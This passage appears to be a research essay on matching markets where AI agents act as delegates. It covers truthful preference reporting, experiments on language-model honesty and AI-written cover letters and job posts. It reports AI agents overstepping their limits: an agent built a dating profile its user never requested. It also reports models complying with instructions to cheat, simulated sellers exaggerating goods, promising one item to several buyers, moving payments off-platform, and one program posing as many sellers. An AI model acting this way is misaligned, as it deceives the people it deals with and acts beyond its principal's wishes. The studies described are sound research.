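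A market designer has to decide which side gets the protection that comes with proposing. Roth favoured individuals over institutions because courts and regulators can inspect how a college chooses its students, especially when it relies on grades, which leaves it less room to lie. Coles and Shorrer suggest that a designer who wants as many matches as possible should let the less risk-averse side propose, since the more cautious side is less likely to truncate its lists. The two suggestions probably conflict in the residency match, where a doctor without a post loses more than a hospital with a vacancy. If delegates act for both sides, the amount of truncation depends heavily on how much risk they take. A doctor's agent that tries to maximise her average rank would truncate more than a doctor who is very afraid of having no job.

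### Why few people could gain in a large market

In markets where each participant wants one partner, a participant can gain by lying only if it has more than one stable partner. Real clearinghouses seem to have very few such participants. Immorlica and Mahdian cite a study by Alvin Roth and Elliott Peranson in which only 21 of the 24,749 applicants in the 1996 residency match could have changed their result by submitting a false list. According to Kojima and Pathak, the same study found that fewer than 1% of the 3,000 to 4,000 hospital programmes could have gained by truncating their lists or hiding posts.

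These counts assume that the submitted lists were honest. Once X has truncated in the market of four, the submitted lists have only one stable matching. A researcher who assumed those lists were honest would conclude that nobody could gain by lying, even though X already had gained by lying. The low figures for hospitals could therefore reflect either a lack of opportunity or opportunities that hospitals had already used.

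One theoretical reason to expect few opportunities to gain from misreporting is that applicants' lists are short. Applicants in the residency match rank about 15 programmes. X gains from turning Ana away only if she takes somebody's place, that person takes somebody else's, and so on until a better worker comes to X. When lists are short, a large market has many unfilled posts, and the chain is much more likely to end at one of them than to return to X.

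Immorlica and Mahdian proved that if one side's lists contain k names drawn at random, with every name equally likely, the expected number of participants on each side with several stable partners is at most e^(k+1) + k², however large the market. The bound rises steeply with the length of the lists:

| Names on each list | Upper bound on participants with several stable partners, per side |
|---|---|
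| 3 | 64 |
| 5 | 428 |
| 10 | about 60,000 |
| 15 | about 8.9 million |

For lists of three, at most 64 participants on each side can be expected to have a reason to lie, even in a market of a million. For lists of 15, the bound is far larger than the number of participants in the residency match. The true number may be much smaller, as the 1996 count suggests, but the formula can't explain that count.

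Kojima and Pathak extend the result to institutions with several places. As the market grows, the proportion of colleges that could gain by misreporting preferences or capacity approaches zero, but those few can include important colleges. In their example, two colleges are so popular that each has a one-in-three chance of being the next name a student puts on her list. With probability 1/36, two students and these two colleges have exactly the preferences of Ana, Ben, X and Y, however many other colleges there are. One of the two colleges can then gain by truncating its list. The example also disproves two of Immorlica and Mahdian's corollaries, which implied that honesty was nearly optimal for everyone. Kojima and Pathak recover that conclusion for markets where popularity is less concentrated.

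Unequal numbers on the two sides have a similar effect, even with complete lists. Ashlagi, Kanoria and Leshno (2017), in *Unbalanced Random Matching Markets*, found that when preferences are random, even the slightest imbalance leaves an essentially unique stable matching. To see how this can happen, suppose a firm Z joins the market of four and would like to hire Ana, who ranks it between X and Y. If X rejects her, she takes the vacancy at Z and never applies to Y, so Y keeps Ben and X gets nobody. If workers outnumber firms instead, those without a job will have applied to every firm on their lists. The firms have therefore already had plenty of good applicants and have little to gain by rejecting one.

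Adding one woman to a balanced market changes the outcome greatly. Ashlagi and colleagues showed that with n men and n + 1 women, few people have more than one stable partner, and in any stable matching men on average rank their partners no lower than 3 log n. For n = 10,000, that is about 28th. The women either stay single or do hardly better than with a partner picked at random. Coles and Shorrer's advice to cut nearly the whole list therefore depends on exactly equal numbers, which are rare in practice. The residency match, for example, has more applicants than positions.

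### Delegates that can rank thousands of options

None of these theorems was about AI delegates, so we can only infer how well their assumptions hold under delegation. The assumption that preference lists are short looks the most vulnerable. Kojima and Pathak attribute short lists partly to the time and money that interviews take, and note that their result fails if students find every college acceptable. Their result allows lists to grow with the market, but only more slowly than the logarithm of the number of colleges. For 4,000 programmes that logarithm is about 8, which is less than the 15 names on a typical list. Since the theorem concerns the limit as markets grow, this doesn't show that 15 is too many for the residency match, but a list of several hundred would clearly not be short in the sense the theorem requires.

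Ana's delegate can't lengthen the effective lists by itself. If it lists 1,000 hospitals and only 15 have interviewed her, the other 985 will presumably leave her off their own lists, and her applications there will fail at once. The length of the effective lists depends on the number of pairs in which both sides would accept each other. That number could grow a great deal if software also conducted the interviews, as it already does for many employers, but it would stay small if doctors and hospitals still insisted on meeting each other.

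Software could also keep lists short. *Stable Matching with Predictions* (2026) models hospitals that use past data to predict where their eventual match will fall in their preferences, and rank only the residents near that point. This saves interviews, but the hospital drops residents from the top of its list as well as the bottom, and a bad prediction could exclude a resident it would have matched with.

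A clearinghouse could cap students' lists to keep schools honest, but the cap could give students a reason to misreport. New York allowed students to rank at most 12 high school programmes out of more than 500. This had little effect on most of them, because about 75% ranked fewer than 12. If every family had a delegate that could rank all 500, the cap would affect nearly everyone. A student who wants 40 programmes but can list only 12 has to consider where she is likely to get in, and she may leave out a favourite to make room for a safe school.

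The effect of unequal numbers should survive delegation better, since an agent that writes a longer list doesn't create any workers or jobs, and longer lists may even strengthen the effect. Kanoria, Min and Qian (2020), in *Which Random Matching Markets Exhibit a Stark Effect of Competition?*, found that the smaller side has a large advantage only when each participant can rank more than about (log n)² partners. For n = 10,000, that is about 85, which is more than most people would rank by hand but very few for an agent. Delegation could therefore make the outcome much worse for the larger side, even while leaving hardly anyone with a reason to lie. If there are slightly more workers than jobs, the workers could go from a reasonably good match to a nearly random one, and no worker could prevent this by changing their own list.

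Even so, national totals can be misleading. A national market with a large surplus of nurses may contain a town where nurses and posts are almost equal in number and nobody wants to move. Agents that know these local conditions might gain by truncating preference lists, even if truncation looks useless based on the national figures.

Better information and faster computers pose only a limited threat to the large-market results. Kojima and Pathak count the colleges that could gain from misreporting if they knew everybody's preferences, so a delegate with perfect predictions wouldn't increase that number. It would, however, make misreporting safer for the few that could gain. For example, a hospital that now has to guess whether its preferred doctor would come may have an agent that is 95% sure.

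AI agents could also change the preferences that people report. An agent that fills gaps in its principal's description with what most people like will make the lists on its side more alike. If all the workers' lists became identical, there would be only one stable matching and no individual could gain by lying. But if the agents all favour the same few employers and disagree about their order, those employers might still gain by misreporting, like the two popular colleges in Kojima and Pathak's example.

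Large employers are a further exception. Kojima and Pathak assume that the number of places at any one college stays below a fixed limit as the market grows. A company that fills a large share of all the jobs in its field doesn't fit this assumption. The people it rejects may displace enough others that some of those others then apply to it. Such a company is also the most likely to have the past data and the software to find a profitable lie. Its delegate may not use them, though. In simulated markets with deferred acceptance, Hoshino and colleagues found that AI agents reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people do.

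## Do AI agents report truthfully when a mechanism asks them to?

The experiment by Hoshino and colleagues is the most direct evidence on this question. Each of their simulated markets had five proposers and five receivers, and each receiver had one place to fill. A language model acted for each proposer. It was given the proposer's true ranking in its prompt and instructed to aim for a match as high on that ranking as possible. The experiment therefore tests only whether agents truthfully report preferences they already know.

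The researchers tested GPT-5.2, with its reasoning mode switched off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash under seven sets of rules, five sets of preferences and three settings (jobs, high schools and nurseries). They ran every combination 100 times with each model, for a total of 21,000 markets. Every agent could see everyone's true rankings, because full information makes a profitable lie easiest to find. In the prompts, the researchers explained each procedure step by step but did not name it or mention whether honesty was the best strategy.

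In the markets with a central mechanism, only the proposers' agents submitted lists, and the receivers' rankings were fixed. These markets are therefore more like school assignment than hiring in which agents represent both sides.

### How the mechanisms work

The study compares deferred acceptance with four alternatives. The simplest is random serial dictatorship, in which proposers go in random order and each takes the best place left, regardless of the receivers' rankings. The Boston mechanism, the city's old school assignment system, uses those rankings, but every acceptance is final.

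Top trading cycles lets proposers swap the places where they have priority. Each proposer points to its favourite receiver, and each receiver points to the proposer it ranks highest. In one of the study's markets, worker C wants firm 4, which ranks D highest, while D wants firm 3, which ranks C highest. These choices form a loop, so C and D both get their first choice and leave. The procedure then repeats with everyone else.

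Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA) starts with ordinary deferred acceptance and then removes claims that hurt others without helping the person who makes them. In the same market, deferred acceptance matches worker A with firm 5, A's last choice. Before that, firm 2 rejected B to hold A, then dropped A for D. EADA deletes firm 2 from A's list and reruns the procedure, repeating this until no such claims remain. A still gets firm 5, but the other four workers all do better.

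If everyone in this market is honest, the workers get the following choices:

| Worker | Deferred acceptance | EADA | Boston | Top trading cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5th | 5th | 1st | 1st |
| B | 3rd | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| C | 4th | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| D | 3rd | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| E | 4th | 3rd | 5th | 5th |

Only deferred acceptance guarantees a stable matching. With honest lists, the other three mechanisms in the table are efficient, meaning that no other matching would help one worker without hurting another, but they can leave blocking pairs. Boston and top trading cycles, for example, both match E to firm 5 and C to firm 4, although E and firm 4 would both rather be matched with each other.

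### Negotiation without a mechanism

Hoshino and colleagues also let agents for both sides negotiate in ordinary language for up to 30 rounds. This part of the experiment most resembles a market with delegates on both sides, and its results were much worse. When the software paired agents at random in each round, no combination of model, setting and preferences produced a stable matching more than 60% of the time, or an efficient one more than 46% of the time. Deferred acceptance produced a stable matching at least 86% of the time. Negotiation improved when proposers could choose whom to approach. Three combinations then reached 99% or 100% stability, but most stayed below 70%.

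Much of the gap probably arises because both parties left the market for good once a receiver accepted an application. An agent that accepted early couldn't switch to a better applicant who came later, which deferred acceptance allows. The comparison is therefore partly between final and provisional acceptances, and conversation itself may not be the cause of the gap.

Fan, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference to Reciprocity*, simulated a decentralised market of 50 men and 50 women, with ages, incomes and other traits based on Chinese survey data. Each agent met a few candidates at a time, and a language model scored them. The agent could then propose to anyone it preferred to its current partner, using past answers to estimate who would say yes. Acceptances were provisional, so an agent could leave its partner if someone it preferred accepted its proposal, until a random draw made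 the relationship permanent.

This market produced slightly higher average welfare than the Gale-Shapley procedure with complete rankings (56.01 against 54.87), although, unlike Gale-Shapley, it left some blocking pairs. This is possible because a stable matching need not have the highest total welfare. Learning who would accept a proposal added little to welfare, since agents that proposed purely by preference scored 55.92.

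However, the marriage market can't show whether agents are honest, because its agents never submit a ranking. The rules also make them accept any proposer who is good enough and better than their current partner, so they couldn't hold out for someone better even if that would benefit them.

### How often the agents told the truth

The table compares the share of agents that submitted their true ranking with the shares that Hoshino and colleagues cite from experiments with people.

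| Mechanism | Can a proposer gain by lying? | Truthful AI agents | Truthful people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | No | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | No | 95% | about 55% |
| Top trading cycles | No | roughly 70–90% with Gemini; usually above EADA with GPT-5.2 | 56–96% |
| EADA | Sometimes | 87% | about 70% |
| Boston | Often | lowest of the five | lower than under deferred acceptance |

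The comparison with people is most direct for deferred acceptance and EADA, because the researchers reused the instructions and two of the markets from a 2024 experiment by Claudia Cerrone, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Onur Kesten. The agents were more honest than people under both mechanisms. Agents were more honest under deferred acceptance, where truthful reporting is the best strategy, while people were more honest under EADA.

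The study's appendix prints EADA's rules as the prompt for deferred acceptance. This is probably a printing error, because agents behaved differently under the two mechanisms in almost every setting, which would be hard to explain if they had read the same rules. A replication should check which prompt the agents received.

The agents were not consistently more honest under strategy-proof mechanisms. Gemini lied more often under top trading cycles, which is strategy-proof, than under EADA, which is not. In two of the five sets of preferences, honest lists would have given an efficient matching under deferred acceptance, EADA and top trading cycles alike. In those two sets, deferred acceptance produced efficient matchings most often because its agents lied least, even though it is the only one of the three with no general guarantee of efficiency.

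Under the Boston mechanism, lying generally worked. In the market of five workers described above, E gets its last choice, firm 5, if it reports truthfully. If E ranks firm 4 first instead, it moves up one place because firm 4 takes it rather than C. By the time C can apply elsewhere, only firm 5 has a vacancy, so C falls from its first choice to its last. E's agent often misreported in this market, and it usually got a partner at least as good as the one it would have got by reporting truthfully.

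Profitable lies under EADA are much harder to find. In another of the study's markets, B gets its third choice, firm 2, if it submits an honest list. B can get its first choice, firm 5, by moving firm 4 from fourth place on the list to third. After its first two choices reject it, B applies to firm 4, which drops D. EADA treats D's earlier claim on firm 4 as one that hurt others without helping D, and deletes it. When the procedure runs again, firm 4 takes E, which would otherwise have taken firm 5, and B gets firm 5. But if B puts firm 4 at the top of the list, as someone used to the Boston mechanism might, B gets firm 4, its fourth choice.

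The agents' lies under EADA often left them worse off, even in markets where a profitable lie existed. Hoshino and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agents had misunderstood the rules or overthought them. These failures are weak evidence that EADA is safe from manipulation. An agent ranking five firms has only 119 false orderings to choose from, and a program that knows everyone's rankings could try them all in a fraction of a second. A delegate that can run code would probably find the profitable lies that GPT-5.2 missed when its reasoning was switched off.

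### Why people lie when honesty is best

People misreport even when a lot is at stake and they have good advice. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer (2020), in *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, studied the Israeli match for graduate programmes in psychology, which uses a version of deferred acceptance. Applicants could rank the same programme separately with and without funding. The organisers told applicants in many ways that honesty was safe, according to *Strategic behavior in a strategy proof environment*, a working paper on the same match. Some applicants still ranked a programme without funding above the same programme with funding. A post on the Market Designer blog, *incentive compatibility is not enough* (2020), suggests they may have been confused.

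Similarly, a 2018 study of the American residency match by Alex Rees-Jones found that a nontrivial fraction of applicants submitted rankings inconsistent with their preferences (summarised in Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026, *Engineering Simplicity*). Researchers can rarely observe true preferences in the field, so Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, gave 1,714 medical students an online experiment immediately after they had taken part in the 2017 match. The researchers considered overconfidence, bad advice and lack of trust, among other possible causes of misreporting.

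Confusion about the procedure is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026) paid 324 parents and 216 students according to the school they got, with £55 for a first choice. Although 88% of participants passed a test on the rules, only 26% of parents reported truthfully under deferred acceptance, about the same as under EADA (29%). Participants who did better on a reasoning test lied more. Under deferred acceptance, participants could not get a better school by lying, but lying also rarely changed anyone's school.

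Those rates are much lower than the 55% and 70% in the AI comparison. Rates in earlier laboratory experiments with deferred acceptance range from 16% to above 90%, so the size of the agents' advantage depends heavily on which human experiment they are compared with. The effect of the Boston mechanism is more consistent. According to the survey *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), nearly every experiment has found that people lie more under Boston than under deferred acceptance or top trading cycles.

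Many parents probably follow rules of thumb that make sense under the Boston mechanism but are useless under deferred acceptance, such as putting a safe school first. A delegate could protect a family from this mistake, but only if the family gives it the true ranking. If the parents have already moved the safe school to the top, an obedient delegate will submit the altered ranking.

### Understanding, training or wording

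An agent can look honest in these experiments without understanding anything, because the prompt contains its true ranking and copying it out counts as truthful. Copying can't explain everything, though, because the same models changed their lists under the Boston mechanism. Random error is also a poor explanation for the misreports. *Modeling and Solving Stable Matching under Probabilistic Preferences with Large Language Models* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that language models choose between partners somewhat randomly, but nearly every list in these experiments was correct under random serial dictatorship.

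Training probably explains part of the honesty. Some agents named the mechanism, or wrote that honesty was the dominant strategy (the best choice whatever the others do), although the prompt contained neither. They had apparently recognised a procedure that many textbooks describe. An agent that relies on recognition may do well with famous mechanisms but badly with new ones, or with famous ones described in unfamiliar words.

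In auctions, a capable model can bid truthfully under one description of the rules and far from truthfully under another. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two other models bid within a few cents of this on average, for items worth up to $49. When the rules were reworded to describe the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70, largely because it often worked out the best bid for an auction in which winners pay their own bid. GPT-5 was unaffected. An auction has prices and no preferences on the seller's side, so these results are weak evidence of how often agents would misreport in a matching market.

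Zhu and colleagues also tested deferred acceptance, so their study is the closest thing to a replication of Hoshino and colleagues' result. But they used older models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3), and again only the proposing side had agents. Four students ranked four schools, and the researchers measured the share of school pairs in the wrong order on each list, which averaged 4.2%. A false list has at least one of its six pairs in the wrong order, so at most about a quarter of the lists were false.

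Small additions to the prompt changed this error rate a lot:

| Addition to the prompt | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|
| None | 4.2% |
| A reminder that rejection only sends an application to the next school | 0.2% |
| An outline of what happens after each acceptance or rejection | 1.7% |
| A suggestion to think one rejection ahead | 7.8% |
| A question about what others expect the agent to do | 9.1% |

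Gemma 3 did worst with the last of these, at 14.3%. None of the additions changed the rules or the students' preferences, so a model that fully understood why honesty was safe would have ignored them. GPT-5.2 was also less truthful when the setting was a job market rather than schools or nurseries, although only the labels differed.

An agent's explanation isn't enough to show whether it understands a mechanism. In Zhu and colleagues' auctions, a sentence explaining why honest bidding was safe cut the older models' average error from $3.20 to $1.95, but none of the 600 plans they wrote after reading it repeated the point. When asked to consider the worst case, they wrote about it much more often but bid no better.

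### An instruction to win

Hoshino and colleagues prompted their agents to get the best match they could, which is a mild instruction to win. In theory, a stronger instruction shouldn't change what a proposer reports under deferred acceptance, because lying can't get it a better match. In practice, it might encourage the kind of thinking about rivals that made the older models less truthful. Neither study tested a principal who tells the agent to win at any cost or to game the system.

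The bigger gap is on the receiving side. Receivers can gain by lying under deferred acceptance, but both studies fixed the receivers' rankings and tested only proposers, who in theory cannot gain by lying. The Boston results suggest that a hiring agent that receives applications, knows the applicants' rankings and wants the best hire would lie whenever it could see that lying would help.

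## Do agents misrepresent the people they speak for, and can anyone still be believed?

A hiring agent can misstate what its principal wants, by submitting a false ranking, or what its principal is like, for example by giving Ana two years of experience she doesn't have. Market rules can make false rankings useless, as deferred acceptance does for proposers, but they offer little protection against false descriptions, because a firm that believes one will sincerely rank the applicant too high. False descriptions are easier to catch, though, because X can phone Ana's last employer, while nobody can look up whether she really prefers X to Y.

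A principal may ask for a false description, or the agent may invent one unprompted. An agent that refused improper requests would prevent the lies that principals ask for, and a more accurate agent would prevent the ones it makes up. But even a perfectly honest agent may write so fluently and with so little effort that the reader learns nothing from its descriptions.

### Two profiles on MoltMatch

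Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, signed up for OpenClaw, a tool that lets an AI agent do tasks such as sending email and shopping online. He told his agent to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and other platforms. According to The Star's *Hot bots*, an AFP report on events in February 2026, the agent then created a MoltMatch profile for him and began screening potential dates, which he hadn't expected. The profile described someone who would build you a custom AI tool because you mentioned a problem, then take you out at midnight to see the city lights. Luo was looking for love, but he said the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am, authentically".

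The agent may not have lied, since Luo didn't say that any particular statement was false. He had given it a broad instruction, and it apparently decided on its own that he wanted a dating profile and how to present him.

Another profile, "June Wu", was clearly false. It had nine matches and was the third most wanted on the site, but its photographs showed June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia. Chong told AFP that she had no AI agent, didn't use dating apps and had not consented. Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, thought the deception had probably begun with a person linking an agent to a fake account on X, because agents on the site can only swipe, match, message and tip.

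These cases are unusually relevant because MoltMatch is a real matching market with AI agents representing both sides. But they are only two anecdotes, from a site so small that nine matches put a profile near the top. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told AFP that when an agent misbehaves, it can be hard to know whether it was poorly designed or the user told it to behave that way. In an experiment, the researchers know what the agent was told to do.

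### When the principal wants a lie

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine reports for them. In the first study, 597 people saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting a six every time paid the most. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others instructed a machine to report them, in one of three ways.

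| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Someone who writes rules has to state the lie, such as "if the die shows two, report six". With the dial, they can ask for profit and let the machine misreport the roll. Köbis and colleagues think this makes cheating easier on the conscience. The figure for the dial probably exaggerates the effect, though, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so people who picked a setting at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. The main findings held when the researchers measured the size of the reported rolls instead. A second study, in which 801 people could choose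 whether to delegate, produced almost the same rates among those who delegated.

In the next study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a machine. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked for more cheating from machines than from humans. When told to report a six every time, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%. But most human agents refused such requests, even though they earned more by complying.

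The researchers repeated this with a tax task, in which participants could hide earnings to reduce a payment to the Red Cross. The models complied with about 60% of the requests to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human agents complied with roughly 25% to 40% of requests to cheat fully.

Warnings helped, but a general reminder about fairness and integrity had little effect on any model except GPT-4 in the die task. The most effective warning was a flat ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's message. A job site with its own writing tool could add a similar ban to every request the tool receives, telling it not to invent qualifications. But the site would need to anticipate each kind of lie, and it couldn't add anything to requests that applicants make to their own agents elsewhere.

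Job seekers' instructions to a delegate are probably more like the dial than the rules. Someone who would never tell an agent to claim falsely that they had managed ten people might well ask it to make their CV as impressive as possible. People may also choose agents because they are dishonest. In a supplementary study, participants who could see how different agents had reported past rolls preferred the dishonest ones, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

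In these experiments, no one on the other side could ask questions, check a claim or refuse to deal with a liar. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones differ greatly in how they respond to a dishonest principal.

### Lies that agents volunteer

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market for second-hand goods in which language models bought and sold for imaginary owners. Every agent had standing instructions to describe goods truthfully and list only what it owned. In some runs, the researchers added an instruction to take money from other traders by overstating the condition of goods or selling things that didn't exist. Each tested model controlled 20 of the 100 agents for a simulated week, in copies of three different markets. The table counts attempts to overstate an item's condition in a listing.

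| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told to exploit other traders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 677 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0 | 102 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 | 272 |

The agents almost never exaggerated on their own, but three of the five readily did so when told to. GPT-5.5 barely responded to the dishonest instruction. GPT-5.4-mini's low figures are less reassuring, because it tried to list 22 items it didn't own under either set of instructions.

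Other failures were common without any prompting. Most often, agents shared personal details or tried to move the conversation or payment off the platform. They also tried to close sales before anyone had inspected or received the goods. All five models tried to promise one item to several buyers, and a GPT-5.5 seller promised its only tablet to two. Under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the tested sellers' deals went through on the platform with an item that was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised. This rose to 33.4% under the dishonest instruction. Sales targets and deadlines also increased attempts to promise one item to several buyers, from 71 to 107, although agents given those instructions weren't told to break any rules. In hiring, a delegate could similarly accept two jobs or offer one post to two people.

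BazaarBench covers a market with prices, and its agents describe goods rather than people. A phone's condition fits into a few grades, such as "good" and "like new", and the simulator records the correct one. An agent describing a person has far more room to exaggerate without saying anything plainly false. For example, whether Ana "led" a project or "contributed to" it may be a matter of opinion. Experiments with phones can't show which word her agent would choose.

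### One seller with many names

Software also makes it easy to pose as several people at once. In *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026), a single program controls up to nine of the twelve sellers in a simulated used-car market. All its cars are poor, but it advertises them as better and writes in a different style under each name so that the listings don't look related. The buyers are language models that see a few listings at a time, each with the seller's score, which is the share of positive votes among its last ten. When the score of one of its names falls below 0.3, the program replaces that name with a new one that starts at 0.8.

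With three false names, the program earned less than 5% of the market's revenue. With nine, it earned 10% to 17%, depending on which model the buyers used, and purchase bids fell from about ten per round to six as buyers turned down more listings. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect reputation scores while the false names' scores fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but ordinary buyers didn't consistently use this difference. With six false names, the program's share of revenue was about 30% lower when buyers were instructed to compare each seller's claims with the price and reputation.

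Karten and colleagues built the fraud into the market, so the simulation measures how well buyers resist deception, not how often agents attempt it. The simulation also relies on giving new names a generous starting score. A lower score would make new names less useful to a fraudster, but it would also put honest newcomers at a disadvantage. One freelancer could run several profiles on a remote-work site in much the same way. Having several profiles is less useful for an ordinary job or a date, because the person eventually has to turn up in person.

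### Why a letter can be informative

Written descriptions can stop being useful even if nobody lies. Suppose half the applicants for a job are able, and the job is worth $100 to any applicant. Employers favour applicants who send a letter tailored to the job. Such a letter raises the chance of being hired by ten percentage points, so it is worth $10 to the applicant. An able applicant quickly understands what the job involves and spends $5 worth of time on the letter, while a less able applicant would have to spend $15 worth. Only able applicants therefore write tailored letters, so an employer who reads one can conclude that the writer is able, even if nothing in the letter can be checked.

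Economists call the letter a signal, an action the other side can learn from because it is harder, or less worthwhile, for people who lack the quality or interest it is meant to show. The idea goes back to a 1973 paper by Michael Spence, and researchers have mostly applied it to education. A signal can also show interest. Someone who applies for 200 jobs can't spend half an hour on each letter, so a carefully tailored one suggests that the applicant wants this job in particular.

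Now suppose a chatbot writes the letter for free. Every applicant sends a tailored letter, so half of the letters come from able applicants, as the employer would have assumed without reading them. Employers stop favouring tailored letters, and able applicants lose their way of standing out, even though every letter may be true.

Cheaper writing isn't always harmful. If a tool cut both costs by a fifth, to $4 and $12, still only the able applicants would write tailored letters, and each would save a dollar. Letters stop distinguishing able applicants once the less able can produce one for under $10.

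### What happened to cover letters

Most of the field evidence on this question comes from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a price and a short letter. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications from 212,000 workers. They had a language model score a large sample of the letters on nine questions, such as whether the writer had clearly read the job post and understood the task. A letter lost its points for tailoring if it was nearly identical to another by the same worker. They also knew how long most workers took between opening a job post and applying.

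Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, raising a letter's score by one standard deviation (the typical spread between letters) improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by about $26, when the average bid was $149. Workers who took longer over an application wrote better letters and, once hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Applicants spent an average of only a minute and a half reading the post and writing the letter, but that was enough to tell stronger applicants from weaker ones.

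By 2024 the same improvement in score was worth about $15. Scores varied more than before, but they no longer predicted whether a worker would do the job well. Letters from the site's own AI writing tool averaged 11.9 out of 18, compared with 5.2 for letters before ChatGPT. Among the AI-written letters, those that took longer tended to score lower.

To estimate who loses from this, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT. Each worker has an ability and a minimum payment they would accept, and chooses a price and how much effort to put into the letter. Abler workers find this effort easier. The letter reflects effort imperfectly, and employers weigh the price against the ability they infer from the letter and the worker's profile. Galdin and Silbert fitted the model to the data and then removed the letters from it.

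Without letters, employers in the simulation hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to need higher pay, so they did badly when they could compete only on price. Wages fell by 5%, and workers as a group were 4% worse off. Employers gained less than 1%, because lower wages made up for the weaker workers they hired.

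These predictions assume that letters carry no information, but real employers in 2024 still gave them some weight. The model's estimates of ability also come from workers' prices and effort, with no separate test of ability. And on Freelancer.com, a lower price can help make up for a worse match. In a purer matching market, a hospital that pays every resident the same, or a person looking for a partner, would get no such discount.

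### How employers adapted

Freelancer.com launched its writing tool in April 2023 for workers on its more expensive memberships, and did not tell employers which workers used it. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) compared workers with and without access, using 5.8 million applications from eight months of that year. They used a simpler measure of tailoring, the overlap between the important words in a letter and those in the job post. Access to the tool increased tailoring, most for workers who had previously sent generic letters.

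After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from an employer to an applicant) fell by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Only about 17% of applications used the tool, but employers also paid less attention to tailoring in the rest. The link with callbacks weakened by 36% for letters written without the tool, compared with 70% for letters written with it. Some of the letters written without the tool may have come from ChatGPT, but workers who still wrote their own probably lost much of the benefit of tailoring too. Employers who had hired on the site before discounted tailored letters more than those who had not.

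The tool's users may not have gained much either. Workers with access received 5% more callbacks, but this estimate didn't hold up in the researchers' robustness checks. Similarly, in two field experiments in *Labor market signals* (2026), language models improved applicants' cover letters, especially the weaker ones, but did not lead to more interviews, because most of the improvement was in standard passages that mattered little to recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they placed more value on good letters written by people.

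Employers on Freelancer.com turned to workers' past records instead. The link between a worker's reputation score and callbacks became 22% stronger, though the score's link with offers hardly changed. In the five months after the launch, Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the overall rates of hiring and job completion. The steady hiring rate is consistent with Galdin and Silbert's simulation, since employers can fill the same number of jobs with different people. But the simulation also predicts lower wages. Perhaps reputation replaced some of the lost information, or five months was too short for wages to fall.

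Relying on reputation disadvantages newcomers, who have none. In Galdin and Silbert's data, workers who had never been hired on the site sent 13% of applications before ChatGPT and 21% afterwards. Their share grew just as employers began to care more about applicants' records.

### Job posts that cost nothing to write

Employers send signals too. An applicant who reads a long, specific job post can reasonably assume that the employer is serious about hiring. *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025) reports an experiment in which randomly chosen new employers on an online job site were offered an AI assistant. Those who used it described what they wanted in two sentences, and GPT-3.5 Turbo drafted the post. About three-quarters of those offered the assistant used it, according to MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*, and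 most of them didn't edit the draft.

Employers offered AI help writing job posts were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing, but they made no more hires. MIT Sloan reports that AI-written posts were 15% less likely to lead to a hire, which almost offsets the extra posts (1.19 × 0.85 is about 1.01). Some of the additional employers only wanted to see who was available. The posts were also vaguer. The assistant might write a request for an experienced go-getter with a background in software where an employer might have asked for four years' experience with two named programming languages.

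Without the assistant, employers who spent longer on a post usually wrote more and attracted more applicants. With it, all the posts were about the same length, and the ones employers had spent the least time on attracted more applicants. Job seekers therefore spent more of their effort applying to the least serious employers. Wiles and Horton estimate that the harm to job seekers from each post was six times the value of the time the employer saved.

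This experiment took place in mid-2023, and a better model might write more specific posts. But it would have to ask the employer questions, since two sentences rarely contain enough detail. Better writing also wouldn't reveal whether the employer intends to hire anyone.

None of these hiring studies had agents writing and reading for both employers and applicants, but the results suggest that such a market would have both problems. The employer's agent would be unable to identify able applicants from their letters, and the applicant's agent would have to choose among posts without knowing which employers were serious and which were only curious.

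### What people can still believe

If agents can easily make false claims, the other side can look for facts that an agent can't produce by writing, the simplest of which is identity. A reliable check on who was behind each account could have stopped the June Wu profile and would make it much harder for one seller to pose as nine.

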